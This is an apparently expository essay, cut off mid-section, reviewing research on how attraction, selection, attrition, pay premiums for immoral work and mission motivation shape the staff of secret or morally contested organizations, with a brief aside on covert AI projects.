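# Who Joins, Stays in and Leaves Secret or Morally Contested Organizations

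## How attraction, selection and attrition shape an organization

Three processes filter the workforce of an organization that hides its purpose or whose purpose many people consider wrong. Some qualified people would never apply to an arms maker, a tobacco company or an intelligence service, recruiters turn others away, and some who join leave once they understand the work. Psychologists, economists and historians have each studied parts of this filtering. It matters because the people who remain are the ones who will notice a hazard and report it, or let it pass. The question of who remains also arises for a covert AI project, meaning an effort to build or use advanced AI that its leaders hide from the public and from those entitled to oversee it. No study of the staff of such a project has come to light, so any conclusion about its workforce is an inference from other settings.

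The usual starting point is attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) theory, which the American organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider developed in the 1980s. Schneider's central claim is that an organization's character comes from who applies, who gets in and who leaves. In *The People Make the Place Complicated*, Jackson and Chung (2008) quote his thesis, from his 1987 presidential address to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, that "the attributes of people ... are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior".

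### Schneider's theory

The argument builds on an older finding that people like those who resemble them. *ASA theory* (Billsberry, 2004) traces this finding to experiments in the 1960s, in which a person's liking for a stranger rose linearly with the proportion of attitudes they shared, and to a 1971 study, in which people preferred workplaces with a "personality" much like their own. Schneider applied the idea to employment.

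Attraction comes before any contact with a recruiter, when people compare their picture of an employer with their own values and temperament and decide whether to apply. In selection, recruiters then choose the applicants who have the attributes they want. They can do this without consciously wanting conformity. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988) point out in *Do People Make the Place?* that recruiters narrow the range of people they hire when they return to the same universities and use the same tests and cut-off scores. Finally, in attrition, people who find that they fit badly tend to leave. The cycle then repeats, with those who stayed now sitting on the hiring panels and giving the next applicants their picture of the organization.

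Schneider therefore predicted that the members of an organization become more alike over time (the homogeneity hypothesis). According to Bretz and colleagues, he expected a workforce of similar people to become less able to respond to threats and opportunities, so that the organization would stagnate and, unless someone counteracted the process, decline and eventually fail.

Jackson and Chung note that equal-opportunity law and the commercial case for a varied workforce both counteract the tendency for an organization's members to become alike. They add that people sort themselves by visible traits such as age, education and ethnicity as well as by personality, and that a researcher who measures only personality can mistake one kind of sorting for another. If business units with more varied personalities were less cohesive, for example, the cause might be friction between engineers and salespeople,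 whose personalities happen to differ, rather than personality itself.

Schneider proposed that people sort by personality, values and attitudes, and most later tests measured personality. For secret or morally contested organizations, the more relevant attribute is moral aversion, which is how much a person dislikes doing work seen as immoral, apart from its pay and effort. The theory is compatible with sorting by moral aversion, but its tests did not measure it, so they provide only limited evidence about these organizations.

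### Selection and socialization

The steps so far concern which people are present and don't require anyone to change. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, a study of European managers, states that under ASA theory, members of an organization are alike because of who enters and who stays, not because belonging to it changes their personalities.

The rival explanation is socialization, a change in people's conduct or values after they join. Billsberry describes a well-known case from an American women's college with a strong liberal tradition, where many students from conservative backgrounds adopted liberal attitudes to win their classmates' acceptance. Someone who surveyed only the final-year students would have found a liberal group but could not have told how many had been liberal when they arrived.

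The two processes can also reinforce each other. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) describes what personality researchers call the corresponsive principle, in which work strengthens the traits that drew a person to it. For example, an outgoing person goes into sales and becomes more outgoing there.

If selection explains why an organization's staff tolerate harm, different recruits would have behaved differently, and a change in hiring could help. If socialization explains it, ordinary recruits would have come to tolerate harm about as much, and the remedy has to be a change in how the organization runs. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure people before they join and then follow both those who stay and those who leave. A survey of current staff is not enough, however large the sample. Selection and socialization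 are hardest to separate when studying the mental habits that let people do harm without blaming themselves, since recruits may bring these habits with them or pick them up from colleagues.

### Secrecy and moral contestation

Secrecy and moral contestation affect recruitment differently, though they often occur together in the notorious cases. Secrecy limits what potential recruits know. A morally contested mission is one that a large share of potential recruits would consider wrong if they knew of it, so it repels those who do.

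Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking center in the Second World War, was secret, and its recruits often had little idea what they would be doing. The work was not much contested, because few Britons of the time would have objected to reading German military messages. Tobacco companies today are morally contested but operate openly. Anyone who applies to one knows what the product does to its users, and people who find that intolerable work somewhere else. The Soviet organization Biopreparat was both secret and morally contested. It developed biological weapons behind a civilian front after the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning them.

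If ASA theory is roughly right, the three cases should produce different workforces. At the tobacco company, most of the moral sorting happens when people decide whether to apply, because they can judge the mission. Where the mission is wholly secret, applicants can't judge it and respond instead to what they can see, such as the pay, the prestige, the technical interest of the work or a cover story. Their moral views may therefore be much like those of other qualified people. Recruiters do know the purpose, though, and can select people with it in mind. Once hired, employees can leave over the mission only if they find out what they are working on and are free to go.

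In a common middle case, recruits know that the work is secret but not what it is. Someone who accepts on those terms is willing to take an employer's purposes on trust. This trait differs from low moral aversion, and a recruiter for a contested project might value it just as highly.

### How the filters compound

Filters that look weak can add up when they act one after another on the same trait. The following figures are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

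In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 qualified people, 20% have low moral aversion to an organization's contested mission, which everyone knows. Half of the low-aversion group would accept a job there, compared with 5% of the rest. Each year, 5% of the low-aversion employees and 30% of the others leave, and nobody new joins.

| Stage (invented figures) | Low moral aversion | Others | Low-aversion share |
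|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Entrants | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| After one year | 95 | 28 | 77% |
| After two years | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| After three years | 86 | 14 | 86% |

A group that made up a fifth of the pool is now six-sevenths of the staff, although nobody has changed their mind about anything. The calculation is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of low-aversion people to others. Each filter multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two groups' chances of getting through it:

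odds after three years = (200/800) × (0.50/0.05) × (0.95/0.70)³ = 0.25 × 10 × 2.5 = 6.25

Odds of 6.25 to 1 correspond to a share of 86%. Entry changes the odds more than departure does, multiplying them by 10, while three years of attrition multiply them by only 2.5. A recruiter who was also twice as likely to pick low-aversion applicants would double the odds and raise the share to about 93%.

Replacement hiring slows the process but doesn't stop it. If the organization fills every vacancy from the same pool on the same terms, the share of low-aversion people is 83.5% after three years and keeps rising toward 94%.

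If the same mission is secret, both groups accept at the same rate because neither knows what there is to object to, so 20% of entrants have low aversion, as in the pool. If entrants never learn the truth, that share should stay the same. If they learn it on arrival and leave at the rates given above, the share rises to 38% after three years. On these assumptions, secrecy gives a contested project a staff more like the pool than openness would, at least until recruiters begin to select for tolerance.

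These results, and how much ASA processes change a real workforce, depend on how far the two groups differ in their rates of joining and leaving. Suppose that 50% of the low-aversion group would accept, compared with 40% of the rest, and that 5% of the low-aversion group and 8% of the rest leave each year. The low-aversion share then rises from 20% in the pool to 26% in the organization after three years, a difference that an observer inside would hardly notice.

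### Testing the theory

*Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) reported the first comprehensive test, using data on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations. The managers, mostly middle-aged white men by Billsberry's description, had completed the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator while attending a leadership course. This questionnaire places people on four scales, one of which runs from extraversion to introversion. The organization a manager worked for accounted for 24% of the variance in scores, or 16% after allowing for differences between industries, according to *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*.

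That substantial difference between organizations does not establish that the people inside any one of them are alike. One firm's managers might score anywhere from 20 to 100 on some scale and average 60, while another's range from 0 to 80 and average 40. With enough managers, a statistical test will detect the gap in averages, even though each firm contains nearly every sort of person. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, make this objection to all the research that compared organizations with one another. They add that the homogeneity hypothesis is about change over time, which data from a single moment cannot reveal. Two firms may have differed from their first day because their founders preferred different kinds of people. Even when a firm does have a narrow range of personalities, the cause could be attraction, selection,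 attrition, socialization or some mixture of them.

Researchers who looked inside organizations found less similarity than the 1998 result suggests. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* covers 2,745 managers in 165 organizations across 30 European countries and uses the same questionnaire. Its statistical model splits the variation in scores among individuals, organizations, industry sectors and countries. Organizations accounted for between 0.3% and 4% of the variance, depending on the scale, and differences among individuals accounted for 93% or more. A separate check tested whether managers within an organization agreed more than chance would produce. About 11% of organizations passed on two of the scales, and 34% and 39% passed on the others. Countries passed more often than organizations.

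Some of the difference between 24% and 4% may come from the different statistical methods, and someone would have to reanalyze the American data with the newer model to find out how much. The agreement check also favors the sceptics, because the organizations supplied fewer than 17 managers each on average, and a real but modest likeness is easy to miss in groups that small. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the hypothesis.

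A more direct test is whether long-serving staff are more alike than newcomers. In *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, Denton (1999) studied 87 store managers, all women, at one bookselling chain. Scores varied less among longer-serving managers on three of the four Myers-Briggs scales, as the theory predicts, and more on extraversion, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Districts with longer-serving managers were more uniform on one scale (a correlation of −0.61) and more varied on extraversion (0.63), but there were only 15 districts. Denton also acknowledges that a sample of current employees mixes the effects of attraction, selection and attrition.

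#### The filters one at a time

The evidence for attraction is thin. Bretz and colleagues measured 14 psychological needs in students close to graduation, then showed them filmed job interviews with two imaginary employers, one that rewarded individual achievement and one that rewarded contributions to the whole organization. The students had to accept one of the two offers. Those who chose the individualistic employer differed somewhat from the others in their need for achievement, but not in the other 13 needs.

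Billsberry studied 621 real applicants to nine British utility companies. He compared their values with those of the companies' employees and senior managers, and with those of people looking for similar work elsewhere. Applicants resembled the staff they hoped to join, but every significant effect disappeared once he controlled for the type of work. People seemed to have chosen an occupation and then applied to whichever company offered it.

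This result is particularly relevant to secret organizations. Billsberry suggests that familiarity and exposure govern where people apply, and few applicants to a water or electricity company know much about its values. Applicants to a secret organization know even less. A notorious organization is different because its reputation reaches people who have never met an employee, and the British result gives little reason to expect them to ignore that reputation.

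The findings on attrition conflict. Billsberry cites a 1991 study of 939 executives in 93 top management teams at American banks and financial holding companies, in which the members who differed most from their colleagues were the most likely to leave. Those differences were in age, education and experience, not personality or values. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* used a personality inventory and found no relationship between homogeneity and departures.

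Oh and colleagues tried to separate the effects of attraction, selection and attrition by measuring personality repeatedly over time. People within organizations grew more alike, most of all in extraversion. Selection contributed most to this similarity, and attraction contributed most to the differences between organizations. If this pattern holds more widely, it is relevant to secret employers, whose recruiters can still choose among applicants who know little about the organization. But applying the results to conscience, rather than personality, requires a further assumption.

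Rossetti and colleagues have the best design for telling selection from socialization, although they studied occupations rather than organizations. They used a representative German survey that measured the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. For every pair of people, they calculated the distance between them in personality, from 0 to 90, and in occupation, from 0 (the same job) to 4 (a different major group). They then looked separately at people who entered an occupation, stayed in one or left for another.

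Rossetti and colleagues found all three processes. People with more similar personalities entered more similar occupations. Those who later left an occupation had initially been less like its other members than the stayers were, and people who remained in similar occupations grew more alike. Because the researchers measured personality at the beginning and end of each period, they could attribute this growing similarity to the years on the job.

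The effects Rossetti and colleagues found are tiny, and they remind readers of this. Between 2005 and 2009, the average distance between two people who both stayed in an occupation was 22.85 points, compared with 22.90 between a stayer and a leaver. Personality, age and sex together explained at most 0.3% of the variation in how similar the occupations were that people entered. Even so, occupation may sort people more strongly than organization does. In *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues studied 6,582 workers and found that people were alike within both organizations and occupations. Several of the studies reviewed in *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* found that occupation or job had a larger effect than organization. The staff of a weapons program made up of physicists may therefore seem alike mainly because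 they share an occupation.

Real filters on personality, then, are much closer to the second set of invented figures (50% against 40%) than to the first. Filters on moral aversion are probably stronger, because revulsion at what an employer does is itself a reason to refuse a job, while being outgoing has only a loose connection with whether someone takes a job at a bookshop. Experiments on the pay people demand for work they see as immoral can measure how much stronger these filters are more directly than any test of ASA theory can.

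#### Forty years of research

*Do the People Make the Place?* (Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues, 2025), published in the January 2026 issue of the *Journal of Management*, is the most thorough review of ASA theory. It covers more than 6,000 articles that cited the theory, and identifies 321 studies that based hypotheses on it. Only 77 of these (24%) tested any aspect of the theory itself, and only one published study directly tested whether ASA processes lead to homogeneity. Many researchers applied this theory about organizations to individuals, teams or occupations. The theory's wide citation is therefore a poor guide to how well it has been confirmed. It is still a sensible way to describe how a workforce can become unusual, but a weak basis for claiming that a particular workforce has become so.

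The evidence supports Schneider's account of the mechanism better than his prediction that homogeneity harms organizations. Van Iddekinge and colleagues report that several studies instead linked homogeneity to better performance. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, for example, describes a 2008 study of 47 military service teams in which teams whose members were more alike in agreeableness received higher performance ratings. Other research links similarity of personality to a company's financial results.

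People who resemble each other may coordinate more easily and trust each other sooner, which would help a secret program that has to work fast and keep quiet. But Denton adds that the effect of homogeneity depends on the level of a trait around which people converge. A shop whose staff are uniformly disagreeable will give uniformly poor service. By the same reasoning, a uniformly cautious team and a team uniformly untroubled by harm to outsiders could be equally cohesive and earn equally good ratings from their superiors, yet treat a hazard very differently.

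## Pay and the willingness to do work seen as immoral

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that actors, opera singers and opera dancers earned "exorbitant rewards" because the public looked down on their trades. He argued that if opinion changed, more people would apply and the pay would fall. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) built a model on this idea and tested it with Swiss wage data, two laboratory labor markets and a survey. (The economist Florian Schneider is not the Benjamin Schneider of ASA theory.) They measured moral aversion, which tests of ASA theory left out.

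### The acceptance model

In the model, a worker accepts a job if the wage, less the cost of effort and the moral discomfort, is worth at least as much as the worker's best alternative:

w − c − θI ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c is the cost of effort and u is the value of the outside option. I is how immoral people generally think the job is, and is zero for a neutral job. Workers differ only in θ (theta), their moral aversion. The model multiplies θ by I, so a neutral job involves no moral loss even for a very scrupulous worker, and any job involves almost none for a worker with almost no aversion.

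For a job that people see as immoral, the condition becomes:

θ ≤ (w − c − u) / I

The right-hand side is a cut-off. Workers with less aversion than this accept the job, and workers with more refuse it.

A neutral employer can fill its posts by paying c + u. At that wage, an employer with a contested mission would attract only people with no aversion to the work, so it has to raise the wage until enough workers accept. The extra pay, called the immorality premium, equals I multiplied by the aversion, θ, of the last worker the employer needs. The people it hires are those with the lowest θ.

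In an invented example, ten workers have levels of moral aversion from 1 to 10. Effort costs each of them 10 francs and each has an outside option worth 20, so a morally neutral job pays 30.

| Perceived immorality of the job | Posts to fill | Wage | Immorality premium | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30 | 0 | Any of the ten |
| 2 | 3 | 36 | 6 | Workers 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 42 | 12 | Workers 1 to 3 |
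| 2 | 6 | 42 | 12 | Workers 1 to 6 |

The worker with an aversion of 1 would have done the job in the second row for 32 francs but receives 36, because the employer has to pay enough to attract worker 3. The workers who mind the work least therefore gain the most from the higher pay needed to attract those with stronger moral objections.

The last row shows the effect of size. An employer that needs six of the ten workers gets a staff whose average aversion is 3.5, compared with 2 for an employer that needs three and 5.5 for the whole pool. A small project recruiting from a large pool could fill its posts entirely with workers who have little aversion, and might not have to pay much of a premium. Schneider and colleagues prove that this premium can be arbitrarily small if enough workers care little about morality, so a contested employer that pays ordinary wages may still have a staff with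 unusually little aversion to its work.

As the paper acknowledges, sorting is only partial in practice because workers also differ in skill and in their other job offers. An engineer with moral qualms and no other offer may accept a job that a colleague with no qualms and three offers turns down.

### Wages in Switzerland and Sweden

To test for a wage premium, Schneider and colleagues first measured how immoral people think each industry is. Before looking at any wages, they chose six industries they expected people to disapprove of: weapons manufacture, tobacco manufacture, tobacco wholesale, gambling, credit granting and banking. They then added 14 others and asked 177 university students to rate all 20.

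Because the researchers might have unconsciously picked industries that suited their hypothesis, they repeated the exercise with a list of 50. Research assistants who did not know the study's purpose nominated the most moral and most immoral industries, and the researchers drew the other 40 at random. Another 45 students rated the list, as did 303 people broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland. The two groups' ratings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.91), although only the students put meat processing on the immoral side of neutral.

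The wage data came from the Swiss Labor Force Survey for 2010 to 2016, with 32,638 observations for the shorter list and 47,935 for the longer one. The estimates below show how much higher the average hourly wage was for each additional standard deviation of perceived immorality, after controlling for age, sex, education, experience, managerial duties, region, and the industry's size and sales, among other things. The last column gives the paper's alternative estimates, which weight observations by industry size, converted to percentages.

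| Industries | Raters | Premium | 95% confidence interval | Premium, weighted by industry size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, chosen by the researchers | 177 students | 14.8% | 6.7% to 22.9% | 7.7% |
| 50, nominated or random | 45 students | 7.4% | 2.0% to 12.9% | 9.5% |
| The same 50 | 303 residents | 9.1% | 5.3% to 13.0% | 9.6% |

The 14.8% figure is the least stable, since it falls by about half under the other weighting. A premium of 7% to 10% is a fairer summary.

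These results are correlations, so they don't establish that workers' scruples cause the higher pay. In the model, the contested job and the neutral job are otherwise equally demanding, which may not be true of a bank and a bakery. Banks may pay well because they are profitable, or because they hire people with abilities that records of education and experience don't capture. Some contested industries may pay more because their jobs are less secure or less pleasant. People may also judge an industry more harshly because they know it pays well. The tens of thousands of observations don't remove these doubts, because perceived immorality varies only among 20 or 50 industries. The wage records also include no measure of the workers' own moral aversion.

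Swedish data allow better controls for ability. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2020), in *The sustainability wage gap*, asked survey participants to classify 95 economic sectors by environmental sustainability and matched the answers to official records of workers and their employers. Workers in the more sustainable sectors earned 10% to 20% less. The records included cognitive and non-cognitive scores from military enlistment tests, so the researchers could compare people of similar measured ability in the same occupation and year. The gap was larger for highly skilled workers. If the same holds for work seen as immoral, a contested employer has to pay the largest premiums to the specialists it most needs.

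The Swedish study still compares people who chose their sectors, and people do not necessarily think it is wrong to work in an unsustainable industry. Krueger and colleagues also describe an online experiment by Burbano in which workers accepted 44% less pay for the same job after learning about the employer's social responsibility. Unlike a study of wage records, such an experiment can hold the job constant.

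### A laboratory market for deceptive advice

In the first of two experiments (Study 1), Schneider and colleagues recruited 240 people from the joint subject pool of two Zurich universities. The researchers first measured moral aversion with a die game. Each participant stated what number they would report for every possible roll of a die, and earned 5 francs plus the number reported. Participants could therefore earn more by lying, but if another participant believed the lie, that person earned nothing and a donation to UNICEF shrank by the cost of treating one child for malaria. The researchers classed 66 participants (27.5%) as having low moral aversion because they lied at least once for gain and never in a way that reduced their earnings. They classed the other 174 as having high moral aversion, and 161 of these reported every roll truthfully.

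Participants then entered a labor market in groups of six. In each of 15 periods, they could name the wages they would work for, and a computer acting as the employers accepted the lowest offers at a common market wage. After every period, the screen showed each worker's photograph, jobs and earnings.

The job was to write advice to a "client" outside the laboratory, who had to choose one of ten options. Nine of them earned the client a franc and paid for a malaria treatment. The tenth earned the client nothing and took a treatment away. In the neutral markets, workers recommended one of the nine. In the immoral markets, they recommended the tenth, on a form with the false statement that it would save the most children and earn the client the most. Clients followed the advice 84% of the time. The effort was the same in both markets, so any difference in pay or recruitment had to come from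 the moral character of the job.

In the immoral markets, low-aversion participants offered to work in 90.6% of periods, and high-aversion participants in 61.6%. More than a fifth of the high-aversion group never offered to work, compared with 4.3% of the low-aversion group. In the neutral markets, almost everyone always took part, and the two groups asked for nearly identical wages. This makes it unlikely that the low-aversion group was simply keener to earn money.

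Wages in the neutral markets settled near 2.90 francs. The immoral job paid 2.58 francs more on average, and the gap grew over the 15 periods even though people who refused the job could see others being paid for it.

The results also allow a rough estimate of how strongly moral aversion filters entry. In an average period, about 76% of the low-aversion participants and 50% of the others had work in the immoral markets, a ratio of about 1.5. If 27.5% of a pool has low aversion, that ratio would raise the group's share of the staff to about 37%, so people with stronger aversion would still hold most of the jobs giving deceptive advice. This filter is much closer to the weak invented filter used earlier to show how selection compounds (50% against 40%) than to the strong one (50% against 5%).

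The filter may be stronger outside the laboratory. A single die game classifies people crudely, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. The market also needed a large share of each six-person group, and according to the model, sorting is weakest when an employer needs much of its pool. But it is hard to know whether people choosing a career would weigh morality more or less heavily than participants choosing how to spend part of an afternoon among strangers.

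Brun, Schneider and Weber did not preregister the analysis of Study 1, which is a weakness. They recorded its design three years after the sessions, in a public trial registry entry titled *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (2020). They did preregister the hypotheses and analysis of the second experiment.

### Preferences among real employers

Several days before the Study 1 sessions, participants filled in an online questionnaire. It first asked, without mentioning morality, how willing they would be to work for 26 well-known companies and organizations and in 20 industries. Separate raters judged how immoral each one was. They rated Marlboro, Monsanto and Glencore the most immoral of the 26 and the Red Cross the most moral.

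Participants who later lied for gain in the die game were more willing than the others to work for firms and industries with bad reputations. For a company rated like Marlboro, the estimates imply a gap of about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These participants still preferred more reputable employers, but less strongly than the others did.

The questionnaire also included nine psychological scales on matters such as honesty, greed and fairness. A combined score from these scales correlated with results in the die game in the expected direction, but only at 0.27. An employer that used a questionnaire like this to pick out recruits untroubled by work seen as immoral would make many mistakes.

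### Why moral workers stayed away

Study 1 did not show clearly why participants refused. When a post stayed empty, no client received bad advice, so a participant who refused might have been trying to prevent harm. With many real jobs, such as a post at an arms company, someone else takes the job if one person turns it down. A person who cared only about the outcome might then do better to accept the job and limit the damage from inside.

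Study 2, with 354 participants in late 2023, recreated that situation. Every market had exactly four jobs. If the human workers asked for too much or stayed out of the market, computer workers did the jobs instead, so refusing could not prevent any harm. Anyone who didn't get one of the four jobs did a harmless task for fixed pay.

In the immoral version, workers chose a false statement that played down child deaths from gun violence, and the researchers then showed it to survey participants in the United States. The workers also moved donation money from Everytown for Gun Safety to the National Rifle Association, which opposes stricter gun laws. Only 11.6% of participants thought it ethical to move money in that direction. In the moral version, workers chose the true statement and moved money the other way. A third version used neutral statements and had no effect on donations.

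Workers had some control over the size of the transfer. Those in the immoral job could move 0.60 francs, or give up 0.20 francs of their own pay to move 0.40. Those in the moral job could move 0.40 francs, or give up 0.20 to move 0.60. The computer workers never gave up pay. A participant who cared only about where the money ended up would have found the two jobs equally attractive, since in either one they could do the same amount of good by giving up 0.20 francs.

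In the immoral markets, the high-aversion group offered to work 79.4% of the time and the low-aversion group 96.8%, and low-aversion participants were 21.5 percentage points more likely to have one of the jobs. The groups did not differ significantly in the moral and neutral markets. The immoral job paid about half a franc more than the moral or neutral job, and over the last five periods its wage was 1.59 times that of the moral job.

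The model accounts for the refusals because θ is an aversion to doing the work oneself, whatever the total harm. Suppose that a worker has an aversion of 3 and the job an immorality of 2, so that accepting brings a loss of 3 × 2 = 6. Giving up 0.2 to reduce the job's immorality by 0.4 lowers the total loss to 3 × 1.6 + 0.2 = 5, which is still far worse than staying out. One participant in an immoral session left on moral grounds, giving up substantial earnings, even though the researchers had made clear that leaving would not change the final donations.

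Reputation may explain part of this aversion. The screen showed who had done the job but not who had paid to reduce its harm, just as acquaintances may know where someone works but not how they behave there. Participants rarely recognized one another, however, so concern for their self-image probably mattered too. Employees of a secret organization who hide their jobs from friends would avoid their friends' disapproval, but the work could still hurt their self-image.

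The same model also predicted that scrupulous people would seek out the moral job and accept lower pay for it, but they did neither. Aversion to doing wrong affected the market, but attraction to doing good had no detectable effect. This is hard to reconcile with the lower wages in sustainable Swedish sectors, unless part of the wage gap is a premium that the less sustainable sectors have to pay.

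### What people did once hired

Schneider and colleagues had good reason to predict, for Study 2, that people with low moral aversion would do harmful jobs with less care for the victims. Across the moral and immoral jobs, low-aversion workers paid for the better outcome in 16% of cases and high-aversion workers in 40%.

Overall, however, workers in the immoral job paid to reduce its harm about 34% of the time, while workers in the moral job paid to increase its benefit about 17% of the time. The difference of 17.2 percentage points was statistically significant and lasted throughout the session.

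The paper offers three explanations, all after the fact. Workers in the immoral job earned more and could better afford the sacrifice. They may also have wanted to make up for taking the job (moral cleansing), while workers in the moral job may have felt that they had already done their share (moral licensing). The income explanation has some support, because holding the market wage constant cuts the difference to 9.9 points, which is no longer statistically significant. The experiment could not test the other two.

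Differences in who got hired do not explain the result. The researchers calculated how often each participant paid for the better outcome when employed, then compared everyone in the immoral markets with everyone in the moral ones. Participants were randomly assigned to the markets, so the two groups should have been alike, yet those in the immoral markets paid more often. Thirteen people in the immoral markets never got the job, but the difference remained even assuming they would all have refused to pay.

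A rough calculation shows that the composition of the staff mattered little here. About 54% of the Study 2 participants had low moral aversion, and sorting would raise their share in the immoral job to about 63%. With the 16% and 40% rates above, that change would lower the frequency of the costly choice from about 27% to 25%. Doing the immoral job rather than the moral one was associated with a 17-point rise in that frequency. Selection brought in people who were individually less likely to limit harm, but the circumstances of the work mattered several times more.

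This is the strongest evidence in the paper against assuming that a contested organization's staff will be careless because of who joined. However, the choice was easy because it cost only 0.20 francs, the instructions explained it, and no manager wanted the worker to choose otherwise. In a real organization, someone who reports a hazard may have to notice it first, then delay the project and risk their career. It is unknown whether well-paid staff would still try to limit harm under those conditions, and one unexpected finding cannot settle the question. The finding does mean that anyone who uses recruits' character to predict how an organization will treat hazards also needs evidence about their working conditions.

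### Dishonesty and what employers reward

The laboratory job had a fixed moral character that everyone could see. Two studies of public service show that, outside the laboratory, the same kind of employer can attract opposite kinds of people, depending on what applicants expect to gain there.

*Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that students in India who cheated on a simple task for money were more likely to want a government job. Cheating on the same task also predicted corrupt behavior among people who already worked for the government. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon, Hjorth and Olsen, 2019) found the reverse in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world. The more honest students there preferred public service, while the dishonest ones cared more about money and leaned toward better-paid private employers.

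The most likely reason for the reversal is that dishonest officials can make more money in India than in Denmark. Where officials can take bribes or draw a salary without turning up, a government job is worth more to someone willing to do so. Danish officials have few such opportunities and may earn less than they would in a private firm. This remains an interpretation, because India and Denmark differ in many other ways that could also explain the reversal. Still, the results count against the idea that government work in itself attracts dishonest people.

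Finance resembles the Indian case more than the Danish one. *Trustworthiness in the financial industry* (Gill, Heinz, Schumacher and Sutter, 2020) measured how trustworthy business and economics students were and later followed up their first jobs. Students who wanted to start a career in finance were less trustworthy than their classmates, and so were those who went on to take jobs in it. The students were tested before these careers began, so working in finance could not have caused the difference, though experiments on bankers' professional identity suggest that working in a bank may also affect honesty.

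Pay can therefore affect what kind of people join. In the acceptance model, everyone values a franc equally, so a higher wage simply brings in workers with stronger scruples. If people differ in how much they care about money, a high wage also attracts those who care about it most, and in Denmark those people tended to be less honest. The Danish researchers concluded that raising public salaries would draw more dishonest candidates. A contested employer that relies on money to overcome people's scruples runs the same risk, while one known for its research or its cause may attract different staff.

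The model also assumes that everyone agrees on how immoral a job is. Someone who thinks the mission is right has no moral objection to the job, however strong their conscience, and will take it without extra pay. An employer that recruits easily at ordinary wages may have found people who don't mind doing wrong, or people who don't think the work is wrong.

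## Ideological commitment and the screening of recruits

People who think a contested mission is right may be few, but an employer may not need many. Suppose 10,000 people are qualified for a project, and 95% of them find its purpose repugnant, 4% don't care and 1% believe in it. A survey would show overwhelming disapproval, yet the 100 believers could fill 50 posts twice over. They would also work for less. If an indifferent worker needs 30 francs, as in the earlier wage example, a believer who values taking part at 12 francs will accept 18.

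Al-Qaida on the Arabian Peninsula (QAP), which fought the Saudi state from 2002 to 2006, recruited from a minority of this kind. In *Recruitment to the QAP*, Hegghammer (2012) calls its campaign radical even by the standards of Saudi jihadists, because recruits would set off suicide bombs in Riyadh instead of joining a conventional war abroad. Although he reports in *The recruiter’s dilemma* (2013) that most Saudis who had fought in Afghanistan, Bosnia or Chechnya were not interested, the group found enough recruits.

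### Workers who share the mission

Besley and Ghatak developed the standard economic model of workers who care about their employer's mission in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), with schools, hospitals and charities in mind. An employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is the probability of success, and it costs the worker e²/2. Because the employer can't observe effort, it pays a low fixed wage and a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. Success is worth V to the employer. It is also worth m to the worker, apart from pay, and m is larger when the two share a mission.

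The worker chooses the effort that maximizes e(b + m) − e²/2, which gives:

e = b + m

A franc of bonus and a franc's worth of belief therefore produce the same effort, but only the bonus costs the employer anything. If the worker has no good offers elsewhere and V is larger than m, the employer does best by paying:

b = (V − m) / 2

The table applies these formulas to an invented project with V = 0.6 and a fixed wage of zero.

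| Worker's motivation (m) | Bonus | Chance of success | Employer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 45% | 0.20 |

The most motivated worker works 50 percent harder than the unmotivated one and earns half the bonus. A worker who cared more about success than the employer did would get no bonus.

The result changes when workers have good offers elsewhere. Suppose an outside job is worth 0.125 to both the first worker, who has no motivation, and the third, who has m = 0.3. To match it, the employer has to pay the first a bonus of 0.5 and the third a bonus of 0.2. Both then put in an effort of 0.5. So for specialists whom other employers want, belief in the mission lowers the wage bill but doesn't make anyone work harder.

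In Besley and Ghatak's model, some workers care only about money. The rest are equally dedicated and differ only in which mission they prefer. Besley and Ghatak prove that the only stable arrangement pairs each dedicated worker with an employer who prefers the same mission. Their proof assumes that each side can see what the other believes, which fails badly for a secret organization. People who share its mission can't apply if they have never heard of it, and its recruiters can't rely on what applicants say they believe.

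Besley and Ghatak cite indirect evidence. For-profit hospitals in America rely more on performance bonuses for their managers than nonprofit hospitals do, as the model predicts. That doesn't establish that the nonprofit managers believe in their work or put more effort into it.

### When an employer wants biased staff

An employer may prefer staff whose views are more extreme than its own. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, studied officials who decide what happens to other people, such as social workers, tax inspectors and police officers. These officials must investigate a case to decide it correctly, their superiors can't easily tell whether they have tried, and they are sympathetic or hostile to the person whose case it is.

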